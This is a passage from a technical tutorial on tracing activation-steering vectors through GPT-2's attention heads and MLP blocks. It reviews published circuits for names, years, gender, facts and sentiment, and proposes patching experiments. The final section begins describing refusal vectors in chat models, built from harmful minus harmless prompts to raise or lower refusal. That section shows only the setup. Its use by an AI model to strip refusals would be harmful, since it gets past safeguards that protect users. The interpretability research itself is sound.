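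Patching adds its own distortion, because a partly reset run combines steered and unsteered inputs in ways that neither original run did. Warning signs are faithfulness that fluctuates sharply as components are added to the circuit, or a circuit that works at the full steering coefficient but fails at half of it. Resetting components to zero is riskier than patching in unsteered outputs. Hanna and colleagues cite advice against it, because zero may lie outside a component's normal range and can break the model even when the component is unimportant. A steering trace always has the unsteered output available, so components can be reset to that instead.

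Random vectors of the same length are useful controls here too. If resetting an MLP block reduces a random vector's effect on the output distribution as much as it reduces the wedding vector's, the block probably responds to any large disturbance. A component that matters only for the wedding vector, at several coefficients and in both directions of patching, is a much better candidate for part of the mechanism.

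## Use what is known about where GPT-2 computes features

Researchers have traced several of GPT-2's behaviours to particular heads and MLP blocks. These findings suggest which components might read or overwrite an injected vector, and at which token, so they can shorten the list of components to patch. Most come from comparing prompts without a steering vector, so the components they identify are only candidates in a steering trace.

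### The indirect-object circuit, step by step

The most detailed map is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task. They worked backwards from the output with path patching. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are, in the order in which the model runs:

1. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token. At "went", they record that "John" came just before.
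2. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", which step 1 marked as following a "John". Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 do similar things less cleanly.
3. At the final "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 give the second "John" 51% of their attention on average. They write a signal that enters the queries of later heads and steers them away from "John".
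4. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" from the same final position and raise its score.

Two of the other ten heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of "Mary". The remaining eight are backups (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9). When the team knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

The circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference, but that doesn't make it complete. A search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently found some that left their logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

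The order of the steps matters a lot for steering because a vector added before layer 6 comes too late to change eight of the 26 heads, including all those in step 1. It can still reach the name movers, which are probably the easiest heads to predict. The team took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP block and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So if a vector turns "Mary" into "Anne" at the name's position, the name movers should write "Anne" at the final position, provided they still attend to the name's position and the vector represents the name in a form they can read.

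Step 3 is harder to steer because its signal is partly a pointer. The four heads transmit the name to avoid ("John") and where it first appeared, and the team separated these by patching in outputs from altered sentences. With unrelated names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same repeated name but the first two names in the opposite order, it fell to −0.99. The results roughly fit

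$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence.

A steering vector recorded at the final "to" may therefore encode "avoid the second name" much more strongly than "avoid John". It could favour the wrong person in a sentence with the names in the opposite order. Averaging over both name orders should remove most of the position signal, but by this formula it would also remove about 70% of the effect.

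### Steering the circuit with averages and sparse features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, edited this circuit with something very close to steering vectors. They described each sentence by the answer name, the repeated name and the order of the names. For each possible value, they averaged a head's activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Anne", they edited the activation $a$ as follows:

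$$a' = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anne}}$$

The added vector, $u_{\text{Anne}} - u_{\text{Mary}}$, is a difference of averages, applied inside the heads instead of to the residual stream. More than 80% of the time, adding it gave the same next-token prediction as patching in activations from a sentence that had the other value. For the repeated name, however, the unmodified model's prediction often matched the patched run almost as well, so the high agreement there is weak evidence of control.

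The team computed the edits for a whole group of heads in advance and inserted them together. When heads are edited one after another, a name mover in layer 10 can respond to the edit in layer 9 and then receive the same edit again. Steering at several layers carries the same risk.

Sparse autoencoders gave much less control. Those trained on sentences from this task could change the name order, and to a small extent the answer name, with edits to two to six features. Those trained on ordinary web text often needed edits to 32 or more, which sometimes replaced nearly all of the reconstruction. The web-text autoencoders did about as well as task-trained ones whose output directions were frozen at random values. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune the autoencoders exhaustively, so better ones may exist, but the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to steer the circuit with a few off-the-shelf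 features.

The query of head 10.0 suggests one reason. It contains the answer name, the repeated name and their order, and removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The autoencoders found many features for individual answer names but few for repeated names, whose directions are slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the answer-name directions, the autoencoders found more features for repeated names. So a steering vector may contain something, and a head may use it, even if an autoencoder shows no feature for it.

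### Circuit Fingerprints: directions from the answer tokens

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, propose that the same directions can both find a circuit and steer it, and that they come from the answer words alone. To find the circuit, they:

1. Run "Mary" and "John" through the model separately, without a sentence, and subtract the last-layer streams. Call the difference $\Delta r$.
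2. Run a normal and a corrupted sentence, and record how each component's output changes.
3. Score each component by how far its change points along $\Delta r$:

$$S_c = \frac{(W_c\,\Delta o_c)\cdot \Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta o_c$ is the change inside the component, and $W_c$ is the matrix that writes it to the stream. Other scores, for connections, use the differences between the two words' queries, keys and values in each head.

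In GPT-2 small, the method did nearly as well as gradient-based attribution. The metric was the gap between circuit and model across circuit sizes, where 0 is perfect. The method scored 0.06 on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 0.03 for the gradient methods, and 0.09 on subject–verb agreement, compared with 0.05 for the integrated-gradient version.

Part of this success may come from GPT-2's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The stream that starts from "Mary" therefore starts with the direction that raises the score of "Mary". If some of that direction remains at the last layer, the score is partly ordinary direct logit attribution. A model with separate matrices would be a better test of the hypothesis.

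To steer, the researchers worked inside the heads that the method had selected. They built a direction for the current answer, $\hat d_s$, and one for the target, $\hat d_t$, both of unit length, and replaced the activation $X$ with

$$X' = X - \lVert d_s - d_t\rVert\,\hat d_s + \lVert d_s - d_t\rVert\,\hat d_t$$

On 100 Mary-and-John prompts, they compared this with patching in activations from corrupted sentences:

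| At full strength | Probability of the correct name | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token directions | 0.014 | −4.07 |
| Activation patching | 0.0 | −7.34 |

Saurez and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-2 small, but don't specify which one produced the figures when they discuss this comparison. Both interventions clearly reverse the answer. They call the effects comparable and treat patching as the upper bound, although the gap of 3.27 logits means that the odds favouring the wrong name are about 26 times higher with patching.

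It's also unclear whether a value closer to −7.34 is better. In GPT-2 small, swapping the roles of the two names should give about −3.5, and Wang's team got −3.16 by reversing both signals in step 3. If the figures do come from GPT-2 small, both interventions push the model further than an ordinary sentence would.

The method has a serious gap as evidence about the circuit. It covers only the final position and ignores indirect effects from earlier ones, but half of the process described above happens at "went" and the second "John". It also attributes the behavior of the step 3 heads mainly to their keys, while Wang and colleagues found that their values mattered most. Path patching seems more trustworthy here because it measures the effect on the final answer.

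### Later years: the heads fetch, the MLP blocks compare

In the indirect-object circuit, attention heads write the answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found a different arrangement in the same model. They used 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and found that the total probability of endings later than the start year (above 32 in this example) exceeded that of the other endings by an average of 81.7 percentage points. They then patched one path at a time with activations from sentences whose start year ended in 01.

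Seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend from the last token to "32" and write that number into the residual stream at the last position. MLP blocks 8 to 11 then use it to favor later years. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after 32, block 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years, and block 8 acts mostly through its effect on the other three blocks. Two figure captions in the paper label heads as 7.11 and 8.10 instead, so it is worth checking the attention patterns before reusing the list.

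When only this circuit received the real start year, the model kept 89.5% of its original score. When everything except the circuit received it, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model gave earlier years more probability than later ones.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which is probably why they appear in both circuits. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The war sentence contains "17" twice, so at the second "17" an induction head attends to "32". A steering vector that changes these two heads could therefore affect names, years and any other repeated text, so a change in them is poor evidence for a topic-specific mechanism.

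In the study, the activations that enter the MLP blocks are ordered by start year, so the year is easy to read from them. Yet removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. A steering vector built from that ordering might therefore have much less effect than its clear structure suggests. The team also didn't find a "later than" neuron. Most of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 had almost no effect individually. The ten most important ones produced a comparison only when added together, and even then it was imperfect.

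### Gender: early neurons and a change of terms

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied prompts such as "The nurse said that", mainly in several sizes of GPT-2. In their worked example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 2.4% and 31.5%. They report the proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she", which is 92.6. The same change is about 4.5 as a logit difference, which is easier to compare with the other results here.

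They then patched single neurons and heads from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" prompt. Much of the effect was concentrated in relatively few components, and larger models had larger gender effects. Their "direct effect" is the effect that remains when one chosen component keeps its old value. It can still pass through every other head and MLP block, so it differs from the direct effect in a steering trace, which bypasses all heads and MLP blocks.

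*What Changed?* (2022) applied the same kind of analysis to original and debiased versions of GPT-2. The effects of the top 2.5% of neurons were concentrated in the word embeddings and the layer just above them. The most important heads, and the layers they were in, differed across versions. A vector injected before layer 6 can only add to or offset what these early neurons have written.

Unless the last word itself reveals a gender, only attention can bring the information from "nurse" to the position that predicts the pronoun. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) makes this argument for studying attention, and searches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with three methods. This role for attention fits well with the early neurons, which could store the association while later heads transmit it.

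### Facts and names in GPT-2 XL

The standard reference for factual recall is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle" so that the model no longer produced the associated fact, then restored single internal states from the clean run. Among the early positions, restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token did the most to recover the fact, mainly through the MLP blocks. Restoring late-layer states at the end of the prompt also helped, mostly through attention.

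In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions. In their account, early and middle MLP blocks add related attributes to the subject's last token. Attention then moves the relation (for example, "is located in") and the subject information to the end of the prompt, where later heads extract the answer.

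Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used steering to find which locations matter. For each layer and token position, they trained one number that strengthens or weakens the activation there, to switch the model between two answers. In GPT-2 XL, on "When Anne met with Tom, Anne gave the book to", the trained numbers strengthened the activation at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and weakened it at "Anne". So name information is still useful at the name's own position about a third of the way through the model.

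They also trained ordinary steering vectors, one per location, five times on the same prompt. The ranking of locations by change in length was nearly the same across runs (a rank correlation of 0.979), but the ranking by change in direction was much less consistent (0.350). The vectors also converged to different directions each time. If you trace a vector trained by gradient descent, it is therefore worth training several and checking which parts of the trace recur.

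### A map, and how well the usual summary fits it

The table lists the locations, with layers numbered from zero. A location in one size of GPT-2 shouldn't be converted to another size by proportion alone. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang's team again found a few heads with large direct effects on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

| Feature | Model | Layers | Heads or MLP blocks | Where the information sits |
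|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" came just before | small | 2, 4 | heads 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" |
| A name is repeated | small | 0–6 | heads 0.1, 0.10, 3.0, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" |
| Which name to avoid | small | 7–8 | heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token |
| The remaining name | small | 9–10 | heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | moved from "Mary" to the last token |
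| The start year | small | 5–9 | heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 | moved from the year to the last token |
| Later than the start year | small | 8–11 | MLP blocks 8–11 | the last token |
| Gender of a profession | several versions | embeddings and first layer | neurons | probably the profession word |
| Facts about a subject | XL | early to middle | MLP blocks | the subject's last token |

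A common summary of such results is that early layers enrich tokens, middle layers move information and late heads write the answer. Factual recall fits this summary best, since Geva's team described roughly that sequence for it. The gender results support the claim about early layers, but the evidence for particular later heads is less consistent.

The indirect-object circuit fits only the end of the summary. Its heads move information from layer 0 onwards, and much of the early computation compares tokens instead of adding knowledge to them. The year circuit contradicts the claim about late heads, since its heads carry the start year and the last MLP blocks compute which endings to favour. The toxic neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium are another example of MLP blocks writing output words.

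A weaker version holds in all of these cases, in which information starts at the token that supplies it, attention carries it to the position that makes the prediction, and later components there produce the answer. But GPT-2's architecture almost guarantees this, because only attention can move information between positions. Researchers also chose tasks in which the decisive word comes well before the answer. This pattern can help show which token to inspect, but it doesn't justify skipping the late MLP blocks or the early heads.

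### From templates to ordinary text

Nearly all of these maps come from sentences with one fixed form, and small changes can matter. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary's good day just before the one in which John gives someone the milk. Repeating the correct name, "Mary", reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. These results support the account in which the circuit detects repetition. They also show that ordinary text, which often repeats names, can easily disrupt it.

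The success rate of about 99% comes from comparing only the two names, so it also misses some failures. On the test sentences that Makelov and colleagues used, GPT-2 small predicts the right name in only 91% of cases, because a third word sometimes scores higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own set.

The year circuit transfers better to related prompts, though unevenly. When Hanna and colleagues kept only the original circuit, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something started and ended, 88.9% on price ranges and 67.8% on a list of rising years. Adding MLP block 7 and two more heads raised the last figure to 90.3%.

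GPT-2 also uses the circuit when it shouldn't. After "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for any two digits, it still predicts a later year. For "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could solve, the model relies on other components and repeats YY. Whether a circuit activates evidently depends more on the form of the text than on the logic of the task. A steering vector might therefore interact with this circuit on one prompt but not on another that means much the same.

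Learned steering has a similar problem. Stoehr and colleagues trained interventions in GPT-2 small on prompts that state a false capital and then ask for it, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". Their score is 0 if the intervention always switches the answer in both directions, and otherwise measures how many logits it falls short by:

| Intervention | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | Different template |
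|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| One scaling number per location | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Scaling computed from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The steering vectors worked almost as well on new countries, but not on a new template. This may be partly because each vector is tied to a fixed token position, which may hold a different word in the new template. There must be another cause, though, because the version in the last row computes its scaling from the current activation and still did almost as badly.

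Some findings in the maps should apply to more kinds of text than the circuits themselves do. Wang's team tested heads on random tokens repeated in the same order, without names or grammar. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most strongly to the previous token of any heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. These roles don't depend on the template, so these heads are good first candidates on ordinary text.

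For a topic such as weddings, it makes sense to start with these heads and the late MLP blocks, then patch every other component on a sample of real sentences. Grouping the sentences by whether they repeat a name, a number or the topic word would show whether the same components matter in each.

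## Work through a case: sentiment in GPT-2 small

Sentiment is a good feature for a first complete trace because Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found both a direction that steers it and a group of heads that process it in GPT-2 small (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They didn't trace the steered run through those heads, so nobody knows whether the vector acts through them. But we can use this circuit to make fairly definite predictions about a steered run, and they are easy to test.

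### The film reviews and the sentiment direction

The prompts are short film reviews with the last word missing, such as "I thought this movie was stunning, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each prompt, the adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative. The outcome is the average logit of five positive words (great, amazing, awesome, good and perfect) minus the average logit of five negative words (terrible, awful, bad, horrible and disgusting).

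All ten answer words are among the 55 adjectives the team used to find the direction, so on a prompt that contains "great", a head that only copies the adjective would look like a head that processes sentiment. A trace should therefore use the 30 held-out adjectives, such as "stunning" and "dismal", which include none of the answer words.

To find the direction, the team recorded the residual stream at the adjective and applied five methods in each layer:

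- **Mean difference** subtracts the average over negative adjectives from the average over positive ones.
- **K-means** sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the line between their centres.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** takes the direction along which the activations vary most, also without labels.
- **Logistic regression** trains a linear probe to separate the two classes and uses its weights.
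- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching between positive and negative prompts changes the answer most.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had at most 0.02 with any of them. The team also tested what each direction picks out in web text, by asking GPT-4 to label tokens from its two extremes. The patching tests below come from Pythia-1.4B, a newer and larger model:

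| Method | Cosine with mean difference (GPT-2 small) | Extreme tokens with the expected sentiment (GPT-2 small) | Answers flipped on film prompts (Pythia) | Answers flipped on real reviews (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| PCA | 0.946 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| DAS | 0.869 | 86% | 100% | 53.5% |
| K-means | 0.831 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |

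Tigges and colleagues interpret the five as noisy estimates of a single direction. That seems right for describing which words are positive, but it may be less accurate for steering. In Pythia, the DAS direction flipped three times as many answers on real reviews as the mean difference did. In GPT-2 small, about a quarter of the DAS direction's squared length is at right angles to the mean difference. This part may contain something the model normally uses, or gradient descent may have found a pathway that is normally inactive. It makes sense to trace both vectors and place more trust in components that appear in both traces.

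The layer a direction comes from also matters. The team tested the K-means directions on an unrelated template, in which an adverb describes a traveller's walk as cheerful or gloomy and the traveller then "felt very" something. In GPT-2 small, the direction from the embeddings classified these adverbs no better than chance (50%), while the one from layer 6 reached 84.2%. Accuracy then fell to 68.4% at layer 9. A vector recorded near the middle of the model is therefore more likely to represent general sentiment rather than just a list of film adjectives.

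### Negation reverses the direction

In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" are negative along the sentiment direction in the first couple of layers and become positive a few layers later. The team compared layers 1 and 10 on 27 negated words and found that the sign flipped for 78% to 100% of them, depending on the method. The median size of the reversal ranged from 44% with PCA to 107% with DAS.

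Some neurons that write along the sentiment direction seem to be involved in handling negation. Neuron 1605 in layer 3 fires on "hesitate" after a negation, and neuron 671 in layer 5 fires on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". The team traced the "hesitate" neuron back to heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and the MLP block in layer 2. Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to a preceding "not", but not to a preceding "always". These examples come from the extremes of the distribution, and the team calls them anecdotal.

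In layer 1, a sentiment vector therefore mostly represents the sentiment of a word by itself, while in layer 10 it represents the sentiment of the same word in context.

### Nine heads bring the sentiment to the last token

Tigges and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, as Wang's team did for the Mary-and-John sentences. They found nine heads in three roles:

| Role | Heads | Where they write | What they mainly attend to |
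|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | the second "movie" | the adjective and the verb |
| Read the summary | 8.5, 9.10 | the final "is" | the second "movie" |
| Read the sentiment words | 9.2, 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | the final "is" | the adjective and the verb |

Head 9.2 belongs partly to both reading groups because it attends to both the adjective and the second "movie". The summary is on the second "movie" because the first comes before the adjective and can't contain information about it.

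Only four heads, 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4, changed the logit difference by at least 5% when patched at the final token. Heads 7.1 and 7.5 changed it by 7% and 4% through the two strongest summary readers, 8.5 and 9.2. The team found the other three heads, 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9, only when it lowered its threshold. The summary therefore carries a fairly small part of the effect on these prompts, and most of the effect probably comes from heads that attend directly to the adjective and the verb.

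To test the role of the sentiment direction, the team patched the circuit at the adjective and verb positions with activations from the opposite review:

| What the team patched | Answers flipped | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sentiment direction | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

These drops fit the flip rates only if 100% means that the positive and negative reviews fully swap scores. On that scale, a 50% drop is a tie and a 54.8% drop is just past it, which would explain why only slightly more than half of the answers flipped.

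On this reading, the sentiment direction accounts for about 73% of the circuit's effect (54.8 / 75), and about a quarter of the full change happens outside the circuit. MLP blocks are obvious candidates for that quarter, since the team studied almost only attention heads.

Two of the heads, 10.1 and 11.9, are also backup name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. They may be general copying heads that happen to carry an adjective here. If so, a large change in 10.1 under a sentiment vector would be weak evidence for a sentiment-specific mechanism. A useful check would be whether a wedding vector of the same length changes the head as much.

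### Summaries on neutral words

The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, and the team found the same use of neutral words on a larger scale in Pythia-2.8B. In their test stories, John hates parties and Mary loves them, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous about a gala. The team froze the attention patterns and replaced the values that the heads read at chosen positions with values from a story in which the preferences were swapped. Replacing the values in the phrases before the commas reduced the logit difference by 38%, and replacing only the values at the two commas reduced it by 37%.

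The summaries became more important with distance. The team inserted irrelevant text after each preference and compared the effects of the full stop and the phrase before it. The full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase with no extra text, and 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

They also tested real film reviews that Pythia had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 18 percentage points. This is strong evidence that Pythia uses sentiment stored at commas, because the reviews weren't written to put commas after opinions. The evidence in GPT-2 small comes from one template and one neutral word. A steered run on longer text could depend on summaries much more than the 7% and 4% effects suggest, but nobody seems to have measured this in GPT-2.

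### Later studies of sentiment in GPT-2

Newer work supports parts of this circuit without testing it directly. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched whole layers of GPT-2 small and measured the change with a sentiment probe on the last layer. In the first experiment, which swapped a positive word for a negative one and patched at that word, layers 0 to 3 had the strongest effects. In the second, with 8,000 pairs covering negation, sarcasm and other kinds of context, most effects peaked in layer 11 and none peaked in layers 4 to 7.

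The middle layers still accounted for 39% of the total effect, so this late peak need not contradict the summary heads in layers 6 and 7. The peak is also partly a product of the method, because the probe reads the last layer and little can interfere with a patch made just before it. The second experiment included plain swaps such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and these also peaked in layer 11, although the same kind of change had peaked at the opposite end of the model in the first experiment. The peak probably depends as much on where and how Hatua patched as on where GPT-2 processes sentiment.

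*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) is a better comparison because it examines individual heads. The researchers prompt GPT-2 to reverse a review's sentiment, as in "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". They measure the logit of a word like "bad" minus that of the original word, "good".

Three of the five heads they single out (7.5, 10.1 and 10.4) are also in the film-review circuit. Five heads drawn at random from layers 6 to 11 would include at least three from that circuit only about 1% of the time. However, both teams' main prompts end in "This movie is", so the studies aren't fully independent.

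Heads 10.1 and 10.4 have much the same role in both studies. They attend from the last token to "good" and promote repeating it, which is a mistake when the task is to reverse the review. Head 7.5 attends from the last token to the label "Negative" (57% of its attention in the published example) and promotes the reversed answer. From the second-to-last token, "movie", it gives 32% of its attention to the label and only 3% to "good". This resembles its role as a summary writer, except that it selects the label instead of the adjective, so it may attend to whichever word currently decides the sentiment.

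Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, so it may only be lowering "good". Copy suppression would also explain why 10.7 contributes most in the cases where the model fails, when "good" is the stronger candidate. Nguyen and colleagues assign the head to the mechanism that transforms sentiment, since it attends to "good" and raises the reversed answer, but it needs a different interpretation. Someone tracing a steering vector could easily make the same mistake if the prompt contains an answer word.

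The study also found that MLP blocks 8 and 9 at the last token help produce the reversed word, using information that head 7.5 brings from the label. So these blocks should be among the first places to look for the quarter of the effect that the nine heads don't explain.

Nguyen and colleagues then steered the model by multiplying the value vector that one head reads at one position. Amplifying head 7.5's value vector at the label, or reversing the sign of head 10.1's at the original adjective, made the reversed word more likely. On real reviews, amplifying head 7.5's value vector raised the share of successfully reversed sentences from under 50% to over 90%, and the sentences matched the originals about as closely as before.

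Combining the two interventions was no better than amplifying head 7.5 alone, because the change in layer 7 also alters the heads in layer 10. These interventions show that the heads can control sentiment, but not that a vector in the residual stream works by controlling them.

### The steering test without a trace

Tigges and colleagues tested such a vector in GPT-2 small. They took a prompt that praises a film and stops at "I thought the movie was just very", and added negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the first layer's residual stream while the model continued it. GPT-4 labelled the continuations, which became gradually more negative as the coefficient decreased. By −17 they were extremely negative but had not completely lost coherence.

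If the direction has unit length and the team added it after the first layer, a coefficient of −17 is moderate. The stream's entries there have a standard deviation of about 2, so its length is about $2\sqrt{768} \approx 55$, and the relative strength $\rho$ is about 0.3. By the end of the model, the stream is about eight times as long, so the original vector would be only about 4% of its length. This suggests that later components may need to amplify the vector, but we would have to calculate its dot product with the output direction to know the size of its direct effect.

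The experiment doesn't settle the matter because it used a different prompt from the circuit analysis, used freely generated text, and recorded no heads. The description also doesn't specify which token positions the team steered, although adding the vector in every forward pass suggests that they steered all of them.

The predictions below are therefore inferences from the circuit. They assume that we steer positive reviews by adding the average vector for negative adjectives minus the average for positive ones, with a coefficient of 1. This moves a typical positive adjective to about where a typical negative one would be, which avoids most of the problems of very strong steering.

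### Prediction 1: a vector on the sentiment words needs the readers

Suppose the experimenter adds the vector before layer 6, only at the adjective and the verb, so that attention heads have to carry its effect to "is". The circuit implies that most of the effect will pass through the nine known heads. The following runs would test this:

1. Run the held-out reviews with and without the vector, and record every head's output.
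2. Repeat the steered run with the three summary writers reset at the second "movie" and the other six heads reset at "is". If steering uses the ordinary circuit, something like three quarters of the effect should disappear.
3. Reset nine other heads from the same layers, several times, to see how much disappears by chance.
4. Install the nine steered outputs in the unsteered run. Most of the effect should appear.

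Resetting every head from layer 6 onwards at all positions must remove the whole effect, which makes it a check on the code. If resetting all these heads removes the effect but resetting only the nine does very little, the vector acts through attention but not through this circuit.

### Prediction 2: a vector at every position can bypass the circuit

When the vector is added at every position, it is already present at "movie" and "is", so the model doesn't have to move it there. The summary writers should matter much less, and resetting all nine heads should remove a smaller share of the effect than in the first experiment. The direct effect and the late MLP blocks at "is" should account for a larger share.

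The heads themselves may not respond very differently. In the example from Nguyen and colleagues, head 10.1 gives "good" 54% of its attention, the start token 37% and all the other tokens 9%. With a vector only on "good", it would write 0.54 times its steering value vector (svv), leaving out the ordinary LayerNorm scale. With the vector everywhere, and assuming that LayerNorm shrinks it to a tenth at the start token, the head would write

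$$0.54 + 0.09 + 0.1 \times 0.37 \approx 0.67$$

times svv, only about a quarter more. If steering every position has a far larger effect than steering the sentiment words, most of the difference must therefore come from other routes, at least for heads with attention patterns like this one.

The simplest test is to add the vector in separate runs at only the sentiment words, only "movie", only "is", and every position. In the "is"-only run, holding all later components at their unsteered outputs gives the direct effect. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 are then recomputed while the heads' outputs stay fixed. Any increase over the direct effect comes from those blocks responding to the vector without any change in attention output.

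### Prediction 3: a late vector misses the summary

A vector on the adjective and verb can reach the second "movie" only if the summary heads run after the injection. The table shows which heads could still read the vector in their known roles:

| Vector added before | Only on the adjective and verb | Only on the second "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | all nine, some through the summary | 8.5, 9.2, 9.10 |
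| Layer 8 | 9.2, 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | 8.5, 9.2, 9.10 |
| Layer 9 | 9.2, 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | 9.2, 9.10 |
| Layer 10 | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | none |
| Layer 11 | 11.9 | none |

Moving the injection from layer 6 to layer 8 should therefore reduce the effect on the short reviews by only about a tenth, if the 7% and 4% effects roughly add up. Moving it past layers 9 and 10 should reduce the effect much more. A vector added only at "movie" should work when injected just before layer 8 but do almost nothing when injected just before layer 10. If it worked equally well in both places, that would be clear evidence that the circuit is missing some readers.

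The experimenter should record a new vector at each layer, so that a coefficient of 1 keeps the same meaning as the residual stream grows. To test whether the summary causes the first small drop, the experimenter can inject before layer 6 but reset heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 at "movie". If it does, the result should be close to that of injecting before layer 8.

Another useful test would be to repeat both runs with a neutral sentence between the review and "Conclusion". If GPT-2 small behaves like Pythia, the summary should matter more and a late injection should lose more of its effect.

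### Prediction 4: negation may reverse an early vector

Suppose a review says the film was "not good", and we add a positive sentiment vector at "good". If we add it before layer 10, it should shift the model's output toward positive sentiment, since the model has already processed the negation by then. Adding it before layer 1 could have the opposite effect, because later layers might reverse the vector along with the word's own sentiment.

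Whether negation reverses the steering vector depends on how GPT-2 handles negation. If the model reverses whatever lies along the sentiment direction, it should reverse the vector too. If it relies on neurons that respond to particular combinations, such as "not" with "hesitate", the vector may pass through unchanged. One can test this by adding the vector before each layer in turn and measuring the change along the sentiment direction at the negated word in layer 10. If the sign of that change depends on the injection layer, freezing the MLP blocks between the injection and measurement points would show whether they cause the reversal.

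### Prediction 5: the contrast pair decides whether attention moves

Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If $x$ is this direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, positive words are roughly $x+y$ and negative words $x-y$. Subtracting negative from positive gives $2y$, which removes $x$, while subtracting neutral words from positive ones would leave $x$ in the vector.

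This could matter for heads 10.1 and 10.4, which have to attend to the charged words to get information from them. If their keys depend on $x$, adding $x+y$ to a neutral word should increase their attention to it, while adding $2y$ should change the information they get from it but hardly change their attention. Comparing their attention to "movie" under the two vectors, scaled to the same length, would test this. If the prediction holds, freezing the attention patterns should reduce the effect of the first vector much more than that of the second.

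## Compare with full traces in newer models

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions in GPT-2, but two studies have followed steering vectors through the components of newer models. Cheng and colleagues traced vectors that make chat models more or less likely to refuse a request. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* examined vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, mostly in the last two layers, where few components are left to trace.

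### A refusal vector uses about a tenth of the edges

Cheng and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their main vector in each model is the average activation on 128 harmful prompts minus the average on 128 harmless ones. They added it near the middle of each model (before layer 15 of 26, 12 of 28 and 20 of 36), at every position, with a coefficient of 1.

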